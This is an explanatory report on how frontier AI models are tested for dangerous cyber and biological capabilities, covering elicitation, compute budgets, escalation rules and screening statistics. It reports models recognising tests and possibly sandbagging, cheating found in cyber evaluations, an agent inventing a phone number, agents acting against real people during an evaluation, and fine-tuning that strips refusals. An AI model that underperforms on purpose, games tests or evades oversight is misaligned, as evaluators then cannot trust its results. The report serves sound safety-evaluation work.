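A test can mislead by providing too much support as well as too little. If the actor is inexperienced, AISI suggests writing prompts as such a person would, perhaps by copying them from recorded conversations. An expert's prompts would show what an expert can get from the model. The evaluator might still want to try expert prompts if the model will be on the market for a year, since people share prompts that work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release, and recommends either leaving a margin for this or giving the results an expiry date.

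The human help allowed in a test should match the scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal using an agent, the criminal could click through a check that blocks the agent, so evaluators shouldn't count that block as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues allow such help but want evaluators to record when, why and how people stepped in. The agent's instructions are also a condition of the test. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent a phone number.

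### OpenAI's test of its open-weight model

OpenAI had to settle these conditions before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the safety case to whether attackers could train the model further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber attacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards making a known biological threat.

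The first question can't be answered by testing the model as released. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined a technically expert attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and checked that it had kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges, with a command line and a browser. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

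The comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Extra training in hacking made no clear difference, and the version that received it scored below o3 on every test. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

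It was right to train the model as an expert would, even though OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do. A novice probably couldn't have assembled the training data, but a skilled person could train a copy and post it for anyone to use, as people have done with "uncensored" versions of other open models.

The conclusion has two weaknesses. It depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3, so if OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would probably have misjudged gpt-oss in the same direction. Attackers may also get more out of the model than OpenAI did, because Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and the weights will still be public when better tools become available.

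The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. This somewhat strengthens their answer to the second question, that the release would not significantly advance the frontier.

The study also shows why the number of attempts a test allows should depend on the scenario. From the model's results on professional-level hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a hospital network.

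### How much computing to allow

A model works through a long task by producing text, which evaluators count in tokens (pieces of text often shorter than a word). If evaluators cap the number of tokens, models run out on the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model it tested completed the network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, AISI would have recorded that no model could complete it.

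Other AISI results follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. Success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from one million to 10 million. A model that solved 5% of tasks within a 10-million-token cap, and another 8% beyond it, would be under the hospital threshold in a test with that cap and over it in a test with a larger budget.

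A larger budget helps only if the model can use it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary of that work, older models gained little because they lost track of what they had done. A larger budget also can't reveal anything more once a model solves nearly all the tasks, so the evaluator then needs longer ones. In another set of AISI results, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens.

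Computing is cheap compared with people. The same summary gives an average of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, and $60 at most. At $60 a run, the hospital group's million dollars would pay for more than 16,000 runs, so money wouldn't limit the group. The evaluator should instead base the budget on how much a stolen account can use before the developer notices. The evaluator can then check this budget by plotting the success rate against it. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the result depends on the cap as well as on the model's ability.

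### When a low score is misleading

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried, had adequate support and did not hold back.

Refusals can completely hide a model's ability from evaluators. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about biological threats. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss model scored zero on this test because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

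Evaluators should report refusals separately from wrong answers, and can find them by searching the transcripts for typical refusal phrases. For dangerous topics, it is better still to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Removing them can damage the model, so evaluators should also check that the copy still does well on an unrelated test. Refusals don't always affect scores. For example, the original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores there.

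Weak elicitation can cause testers to miss an ability even when the model cooperates. The prompt may be confusing, a tool may be broken, or the hosting company may be running a degraded version of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with those the developer has published and investigating any large gap. The Frontier Model Forum treats widely varying results on similar tasks as another sign that something is wrong with the test. It also asks testers to separate faults that anyone could fix, such as a poor prompt, from limits that an attacker would probably run into too.

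More elicitation can also inflate the score if the evaluator adjusts the prompts on the same questions used for the final result. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests trying things out on two to five questions, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final test. With that split, the hospital evaluator would need 200 to 300 networks to keep 60 for the final test. But the network says the absolute number of questions matters more than the share, so a few dozen simpler networks might be enough for adjusting the prompts.

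To show that they had tried hard enough, Wallace and colleagues used several methods on the same hacking tests, including training the model on successful examples from another system and having it choose between several possible next moves. No method added more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that a slightly better prompt would have changed the result, though a method nobody tried might have.

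A model that recognises the test is the hardest case to detect. Kapoor and colleagues cite work from Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that documents this recognition across several generations of models. In RepliBench, it lowered some models' scores. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily sandbag, or fail on purpose, but an evaluator who sees only the score can't tell sandbagging from inability.

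Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in a test. They argue that a model's knowing it is being tested mainly threatens tests of its intentions, because completing a task shows that the model can do it, whatever it believed at the time. That argument holds when a model succeeds, but it doesn't help a committee that wants to rule a capability out, because a model that fails may have done so deliberately.

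The checks for this are indirect:

- Compare the score with what the model's other results would predict. The Forum treats unexpectedly low scores as grounds for further testing.
- Run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, and see whether the scores differ.
- Train the model briefly on a few of the tasks. A sudden jump suggests that the ability was already there, although the model may only have learned the format.
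- Read the transcripts for remarks about being tested. The international network warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this.

None of these checks would reliably expose a model that held back consistently across every related test. Success on a realistic task is still good evidence of ability, but a low score from a model that often recognises tests supports a weaker claim than the upper bounds calculated earlier suggest.

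### Whether trials with people should be routine

Most of the formats above leave out the person using the model. The central argument of *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* is that benchmarks, outside raters and red teaming don't measure harmful uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. The paper calls for trials of harmful uplift to become as routine as benchmark scores, and points out that leading companies have acknowledged the importance of measuring it. OpenAI's commitment refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's to whether a model can "significantly help" someone, and a test of the model alone can't establish either.

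There is little evidence so far from trials on harmful tasks. The paper lists nine published results, four of which give no sample size. The largest trial had 100 participants in four groups. The MIT researchers want future trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They also insist that "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety. Researchers can claim safety only if a trial shows that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

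They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it becomes unstable when few people succeed without the model. If nobody in the control group succeeds and one person with the model does, the ratio U is infinite, and the researchers propose treating that as a sign of a new capability. But if the groups are the same size and the model is useless, a single success is equally likely to occur in either group, so an infinite ratio from a small trial is a reason to run a larger trial.

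The ratio also determines the cost. Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. At the usual 5% significance level, and with a 95% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 13 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The MIT researchers give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. If the hospital group reaches the records 5% of the time without help, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 77 people per group. But the hospital committee's limit was a doubling, from 5% to 10%, and detecting that takes about 715 people per group. At four working days per person, the two groups would need 5,720 days, or 26 years of work for one person. A trial that grades how far people get can use fewer people, but it measures progress rather than success.

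Before the MIT paper appeared, the Frontier Model Forum had objected that these studies are "extremely resource intensive." It doubts that running one for every model would be feasible or even informative. It would rather run them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then apply the findings to representative models.

The two positions are closer than they look. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* accepts that repeating a full trial too often would halt evaluation. It proposes using a formula fitted to earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is too high. The remaining dispute is whether a worrying prediction should trigger a trial of that particular model.

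The forecasting formula does not exist yet, and nine results on different tasks, several without a sample size, are too few to fit one. So even someone who accepts the Forum's view on cost has a reason to want more trials on comparable tasks now. Developers could share some of the expense by using the same control group, which works without the new model, as a baseline for several developers' models. They would need to test on the same tasks at about the same time, and they would still have to replace the control group as free models improve.

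## Deciding when to move from a cheap test to a costlier one

The committee could save most of the 240 operator-days that the hospital test takes by first running a screening test, in which each model attacks simplified networks by itself and a program scores the attempts. The committee would then escalate, by bringing in the operators, only for models that do worryingly well.

As with the threshold, the committee should write down its rules for escalation before anyone runs the test.

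### What should trigger a costlier test

The rules in the last column are invented for the hospital committee.

| Trigger | Reason to escalate | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the threshold | A small error in the score could put the model on the wrong side | It breaks into 20% or more of the simplified networks |
| Jump over earlier models | Experience with weaker models may no longer show what a score means in practice | It scores 15 points above its predecessor |
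| New kind of ability | The cheap test may not exercise it | It can now operate hospital software through the screen |
| Elapsed time | Attackers' tools and methods have improved since the last full test | Six months have passed |
| Saturation | Strong and very strong models get the same score | It scores above 90% |
| Unexpectedly low score | The model may have refused, lacked a working tool or held back | It scores 10 points below its predecessor |
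| Disagreement between tests | At least one test measures something other than the evaluator thought | It does well in networks but badly on questions about network security |

How much a model's distance from the danger threshold matters depends on how reliably benchmark scores reflect real ability. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a modest gain without deeper testing if the model is far below the threshold, because even a large measurement error would still leave it well short. Many developers also run a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or time, however far the model is from the threshold. The Forum says developers may err on the side of testing too many models, since missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

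In 2024, AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. A model moved from automated tests to some expert red teaming if it showed a relevant gain over the best previous model in an area of concern. A large gain, or a worrying result in the second tier, led to full red teaming and possibly a trial with people. Surprising results could also trigger escalation, even if they didn't look dangerous.

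The right interval between full tests depends on how fast models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months by the UK institute's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. In six months, task length grows by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. A committee that had chosen a six-month interval in November would have needed to shorten it to three and a half months to allow the same growth between tests. Two later models exceeded even the faster trend.

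Some events should trigger a new test regardless of the testing schedule. AISI lists changes to the system, such as adding web search, extending its working memory or letting customers train the model further. It also lists outside developments, such as new agent software or a new way to bypass safeguards.

The UK institute's longest cyber tasks are saturated and no longer distinguish Claude Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Help Net Security reports that in a costlier test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the simulation could still distinguish the models because neither succeeded every time.

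The next step depends on which of these triggers occurred. If a score is close to the threshold, more attempts may show which side it falls on. If a test is saturated, harder tasks may be enough. If a score is unexpectedly low, the evaluator should first read the transcripts and check the tools, which takes hours, and bring in operators only if the score remains unexplained.

### The rules companies use

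OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, combines two layers of testing. Scalable evaluations are automated tests the company can run often. Deep dives are slower studies that check what the automated tests suggest. The deep dives involve experts and outside researchers, according to Kumari's press survey from late 2026, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

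Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also strengthened its requirements for each stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Reaching a new stage is therefore a reason to move to a costlier test, even if the automated scores haven't changed.

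Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company's tests use early-warning levels, which should trigger an alert before a model reaches the critical ones. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of the first framework in 2024, a Google DeepMind researcher said the alert commits the company to put deployment or security measures in place. The researcher conceded that the tests at the time were much easier than the critical levels and connected only roughly to the threat models.

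An early warning is useful only if the evaluator can estimate how much time remains. The talk proposed measuring, in bits, how much help a model needs to finish a task. If a person picks the best of 16 actions the model suggests, that is at most four bits of help. As a simplification, a model that needs b bits of help has about a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of succeeding alone. Suppose one model needs 12 bits and its successor, six months later, needs eight. Both would probably score zero on a pass-or-fail test, although the chance of success has risen from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 256. At the same pace, a later model would reach a 10% success rate, or 3.3 bits, in another seven months. A committee that tests every six months would have only one more test before then, so it should move to the costlier test now.

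Two earlier rules, neither still in force, relied more on fixed numbers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. It also required one when six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in further training.

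One advantage of such rules was that developers could estimate effective compute before running any test, so the trigger couldn't saturate and a model couldn't avoid it by deliberately underperforming. But a model can become more dangerous through better tools, without further training, so the rules also needed to trigger tests after a set amount of time.

Anthropic argued in a research paper of 13 November 2026, summarised by Kumari, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model could refuse at first and then give harmful information after the user rephrases the request several times. A good score on a single-prompt test is therefore a weak reason not to move to a costlier one.

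All layered rules depend on how often the cheap layer misses a dangerous model. AISI listed this among its open questions in 2024.

### What a screening test can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the models a committee considers are dangerous, meaning that they exceed the hospital threshold. The automated test flags 95% of the dangerous models, which is its sensitivity. It passes 70% of the harmless ones, which is its specificity. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

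| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

The test flags 36.5% of the models, but only 26% of those are dangerous, because harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. Of the models that pass, 0.8% are dangerous. A flag is therefore a good reason to test a model further, but not enough to conclude that it is dangerous.

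If models improve until nearly all of them score high enough on the automated test to be flagged, its specificity might fall to 5%. With sensitivity still at 95%, the test would flag 95% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones, so neither result would change the estimated 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Even if sensitivity rose to 99%, a flag would raise the estimate only to 10.4%. An unflagged model's estimate would fall to 2.2%, but fewer than one model in twenty would go unflagged.

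To measure the screening test's sensitivity, the committee has to know which models were dangerous, including those that passed. If it gives the operator test only to flagged models, it will miss the five dangerous models that passed, and the screening test will appear to catch every dangerous model. It can correct for this by also giving the operator test to a random sample of the models that pass. But a tenth of those 635 models would include an average of only 0.5 dangerous models. No single company releases enough models for a precise estimate, so companies would have to pool results and still rely partly on older models whose abilities are already known.

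### What the second test is worth

The committee now has a flagged model with a 26% chance of being dangerous. It can add safeguards that prevent the harm completely, at a loss of 20 units in delay, lost customers and staff time. Releasing the model without them would lose 100 units if the model is dangerous, an average loss of 26 units. The committee should add the safeguards because 20 is less than 26.

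The operator test might let it avoid that cost. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of harmless ones, and the committee adds safeguards only if the model fails:

- The model fails with probability 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.74 × 0.05, or about 27%. Safeguards in those cases cost 5.4 units on average.
- The model is dangerous and passes with probability 0.26 × 0.10, or 2.6%. Harm in those cases costs 2.6 units on average.

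The test lowers the total from 20 units to 8, so it is worth about 12. The committee should run it if the work and the delay together come to less than that.

If the loss from unguarded harm is 500 units instead of 100, the average loss from missed models is 13 units. The total rises to 18.4 units, and the same test is worth only about 1.6.

| Cost of unguarded harm | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
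|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No safeguards | 13.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | Safeguards | 20 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 300 | Safeguards | 20 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| 500 | Safeguards | 20 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| 600 | Safeguards | 20 | 20, since the committee would add them anyway | 0 |

The test loses value as the harm grows, because a clean result still leaves a 3.6% chance that the model is dangerous. Once the harm would cost more than 560 units, the expected cost of that remaining risk exceeds the cost of the safeguards. The committee would then add the safeguards after either result, so it gains nothing from running the test.

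Improving the test's sensitivity would raise its value much more than improving its specificity. With harm at 500 units, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase the test's value from 1.6 to about 12.8 units. Eliminating false alarms would increase it only to 2.3. An evaluator with money to improve a test for severe harm should spend it on finding what dangerous models can do, for example through better elicitation.

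### Safeguards as a precaution

When a test is worth so little, a developer can treat the flagged model as dangerous without proving that it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent. The Frontier Model Forum describes an intermediate option in which developers install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible capabilities, then begin a limited release while they continue the detailed tests.

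This course costs less if the company can reuse safeguards. Adding filters and monitoring that it already built for an earlier model might cost five units instead of 20. The value of the operator test would then fall from 12 units to one if the harm is 100 units, and would be zero if the harm is 500 units.

The figures above assume that safeguards always work. If they prevent only nine-tenths of the harm, the test's value in the 500-unit case rises from 1.6 units to 2.9, because adding safeguards to every flagged model prevents less harm for the same price. Safeguards also have drawbacks that a committee might overlook, such as refusing requests from a hospital's own security staff. For an open-weight release, the only choice is to publish the model or withhold it, so a test may be worth a great deal even if the harm is severe.

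A company that adds safeguards to flagged models as a precaution, without running the costlier test, may never learn whether those models were dangerous. It then can't improve its screening test, and may burden its customers with unnecessary safeguards for years. It therefore needs to run the costlier test on some models even when the immediate decision doesn't require it.

### When both tests make the same mistake

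The calculation assumes that the operator test's errors are independent of the earlier test's, but two tests of one model often share a source of error. A limit on compute can make a capable model fail both. Cheating can inflate both scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

Suppose the committee gives both tests to every model and adds safeguards if a model fails either. If the tests' errors are independent, 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, of dangerous models pass both. If the operators miss every dangerous model that the automated test misses, 5% pass both, ten times as many.

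The two tests may also share false alarms, because the simplified and full networks might contain the same unrealistic weakness. The 5% of harmless models that fail the operator test could then all be ones the automated test had already flagged. Among flagged harmless models, the operator test's false-alarm rate would be 17% instead of 5%. With harm at 500 units, this would reduce the second test's value from 1.6 units to zero.

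The greatest danger is that a committee will trust a sensitivity figure that doesn't apply to the model it is evaluating. A flagged model might do well on short tasks but run out of compute in the full networks, or hold back once operators are watching. If the test's true sensitivity on such models is 80% instead of 90%, a committee that drops the safeguards after a clean result has an expected loss of about 31 units in the 500-unit case, which is 11 units more than if it had added safeguards without running the test.

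Running the same model longer on the same kind of network mostly repeats the first test, so the second test should differ in more than price. It helps to use tasks by different authors, a different method of eliciting the model's abilities, and people instead of an automated agent.

### When to start with the costly test

Escalation rules usually send flagged models to the costlier test. For very severe harm, that can be the wrong way round. With the invented figures, and independent errors, one operator test is worth the following:

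| Cost of unguarded harm | Test on a flagged model | Test on a model that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

With harm at 500 units, the committee will almost certainly add safeguards to a flagged model even without an operator test. But if a model passed, the committee would release it without safeguards, so an operator test could still prevent a mistake. If an operator test costs less than 1.6 units, the committee should run it on every model and can skip the automated test. If it costs between 1.6 and 2.4 units, the committee should put safeguards on the flagged models and run the operator test only on those that passed. This conclusion relies heavily on operators catching what the automated test misses, because if both tests miss the same problems, running the operator test on the models that passed finds nothing.

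An evaluator may also start with the costly test for simpler reasons. The cheap test may be saturated, so running it would waste time, or a new kind of ability may not have a cheap test yet. A pass on the screening test would rarely be enough before an open-weight release or when experts already expect the model to be dangerous. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous were 60% instead of 10%, 9.7% of the models that pass the screening test would still be dangerous.

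### When to stop

The committee can stop moving to costlier tests when no further result would change its decision, and the evaluator can apply the same rule within a single test. The hospital committee allows release to approved customers only after zero or one success in 60 networks, so a second success rules out that release whatever happens in the remaining networks. If the true success rate is 20%, the second success comes after ten networks on average, and stopping there takes 40 operator-days instead of 240. But the committee also strengthens its protection of the weights after 11 successes, so the evaluator has to continue if that decision is urgent.

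Stopping whenever the results look good adds errors. A model with a success rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of failing in 29 networks in a row and so appearing to be below the threshold. If the evaluator adjusts the test and starts again after a series that includes a success, the chance of getting at least one series with no successes is 9.2% after two tries and 13.5% after three. An evaluator who repairs a faulty test should report the earlier series and the reason for discarding it.

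Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that evaluators should use sequential testing more widely, with stopping rules instead of a fixed number of questions. They point out that ranking models, selecting one and checking progress during development need different amounts of data. A fixed number is therefore too large for some purposes and too small for others.

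The UK institute's free tool, optstop, applies this to automated tests. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool keeps updating the range in which the model's true performance probably lies, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops sampling when the range is narrow enough or when more data no longer changes it. If neither happens, the evaluator runs the whole planned test. The tasks must be in random order so that the early ones don't bias the estimate.

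Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports tests of this method in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. In a typical design with 200 questions and ten repetitions of each, the method cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs and reached the same overall conclusions as the full test. AISI used public benchmarks in mathematics, science and writing for these tests, and expects a smaller reduction if an evaluator plans fewer runs. The hospital test has only one attempt per network, so there is much less to cut.

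A single rare success can be the most important result of a test for severe harm, so the tool requires more data before it stops if estimated success is below 1%. The evaluator also has to choose the precision with the threshold in mind. A range of five points either side is more than enough to show that a model with a 40% success rate exceeds a 10% threshold. For a model at 9%, the same range includes the threshold, so the evaluator should continue testing.

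AISI suggests first trying the tool on finished evaluations, then running it alongside full tests to report what it would have saved, and only then letting it stop tests. Evaluators could introduce any new stopping rule this way.

### Trials that serve several models

A trial with people can take so long that the model being tested is out of date by the end. The trial may still be worth running, because many of its findings are about people and obstacles and also apply to later models. AISI uses such studies to learn what level of capability would cause concern, then tracks that capability with cheaper automated tests.

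Suppose a trial costs six units and would be worth 1.6 units for one release, as in the 500-unit example. It isn't worth running for that release alone, but if the findings apply equally well to five similar models, they are worth about eight units, which is more than the trial costs. The trial can also improve the screening test. If the committee learns from it which automated tasks matter and raises the screening test's specificity from 70% to 85% without losing sensitivity, the test will flag 230 models in 1,000 instead of 365, and 41% of the flagged models will be dangerous instead of 26%.

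This arithmetic supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for running trials periodically, and more often when the screening test no longer predicts how people perform. The support is weaker if a new model works differently, for instance by completing the whole attack instead of advising a person. The committee then needs a trial of that model, or a test of the model acting alone, before it can apply earlier findings to it. The Forum adds that a developer may want a trial at any stage to check whether an assumed bottleneck is real, whatever the other tests have found.

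### Timing, and what deadlines do to the choice

Tests for some risks have to begin during training, because a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers can cause harm inside the company, and a state might steal the weights before training ends. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access, so the Frontier Model Forum accepts testing for it closer to release.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

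Testing everything throughout training would be impractical, so developers look for leading indicators. The Forum mentions benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate perplexity before the model can follow instructions. If an indicator suddenly departs from its usual pattern, they test the model more closely. Some developers exempt training runs that use less than a certain amount of computing, but make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

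A model also keeps changing between an early test and its release. The Forum describes attempts to evaluate a snapshot taken during training, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within limits. It considers these methods unreliable so far, so developers make conservative assumptions about how much a model may still improve. An evaluator who finishes the operator test on a snapshot should leave time to repeat at least part of it on the final version.

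Outside evaluators face the same problem if they see a model only before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving them access similar to an employee's. They would assess internal use continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with a clear procedure for escalating concerns. They could then notice a trigger, such as a new tool or a change in permissions, even when it doesn't coincide with a release.

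Deadlines mainly distort the choice of cut-off. A team that knows each flag will delay a launch has a reason to flag fewer models. Suppose it raises the cut-off so that the screening test catches 80% of dangerous models instead of 95%, and passes 92% of harmless ones instead of 70%. The test now flags 152 models in 1,000 instead of 365, but 2.4% of the models that pass are dangerous, three times the previous share. The change might be reasonable if the committee made it openly and considered the possible harm, but it is much harder to defend if it is made three weeks before a launch.

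A deadline can also lead a team to pick whichever test will finish in time and then treat its result as an answer to the larger question. The Forum recommends separating the people who run the assessments from those who build the models, and leaving time in the schedule for unexpected findings. It notes that developers may also separate the testers from those who make the final decision. These arrangements help, but the committee still needs a rule for what happens if the costlier test isn't finished by the deadline. The safest default is to treat the model as flagged, which means the company either keeps it internal or releases it with full safeguards.

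The test may be delayed for reasons unrelated to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation activity. A developer that had planned to rely on one of the paused tests in September would have needed a second evaluator or a later release date.

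## Worked example: a novice trying to make a pathogen

A person with a science degree but no laboratory training wants to make a dangerous virus, and has a few months, an internet connection and an AI model that doesn't refuse. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a similar threat model, in which people with basic technical backgrounds use an AI model to obtain and deploy a biological weapon. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards before release.

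Experts usually name four obstacles for such a person. The table shows the main tests aimed at each.

| Obstacle | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the biology | Sets of questions about facts and methods | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Planning the work | Studies in which people write instructions or a full plan | Carrying out the plan |
| Troubleshooting, or finding out why an experiment failed | The Virology Capabilities Test | Noticing the failure in the first place |
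| Hands-on skill | A laboratory trial with 153 novices | Finding a laboratory, and working with anything dangerous |

The last column points to a fifth obstacle, getting a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' tests, Ho and Berg (2025) cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and difficult to acquire without being noticed. Ho and Berg found that existing tests barely address this obstacle.

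### Questions about failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work with viruses. The questions often include a picture, and SecureBio tried to write ones whose answers aren't on the internet. Each question lists several statements, and in the hardest version the model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

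The all-or-nothing scoring makes that figure look worse than it is. If a question had five statements and an expert judged each correctly 74% of the time, the expert would get all five right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model that scored 61% would judge about 91% of the statements correctly, which is better than the expert's 74% but not three times as good.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the test by May 2026, about as well as teams of leading virologists. In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28%. The two results may come from different models, but the gap suggests that users don't benefit from much of a model's ability, even on a written test.

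Anthropic set its threshold for this test at the experts' average. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had already passed it, so Opus 4's pass was little evidence of whether it was more dangerous. No model was close to a perfect score, so a higher threshold could still have distinguished between them, but someone would have had to justify where to put it.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the other common question sets. One part of LAB-Bench, a public set about biological research, tests whether models can find errors that its writers planted in published instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. They liken WMDP, another public set, to a science quiz. They find low scores on such tests reassuring but high scores hard to interpret.

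Results from tests with the same name aren't always comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with 279 questions, while the Hindustan Times gives 322. Beam's developers excluded the 172 questions that need images, so their result covers only 107. They say the test measures risk-relevant virology knowledge but don't claim it measures the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

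### Writing instructions for an experiment

To test planning, the UK's AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

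The institute grades AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked the scale by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory, so a rating of "feasible" is based on more than an opinion about how good the text looks.

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.7 times as high in the group with models. The success rates differ by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply about 34% for the group with models, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% had, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. To use the result in a chain of steps, an evaluator needs both success rates as well as the ratio.

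The study also stops at the written page. As CSIS points out, it provides evidence about writing protocols and none about producing a virus.

### Anthropic's planning trial

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested a longer part of the scenario. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

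The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

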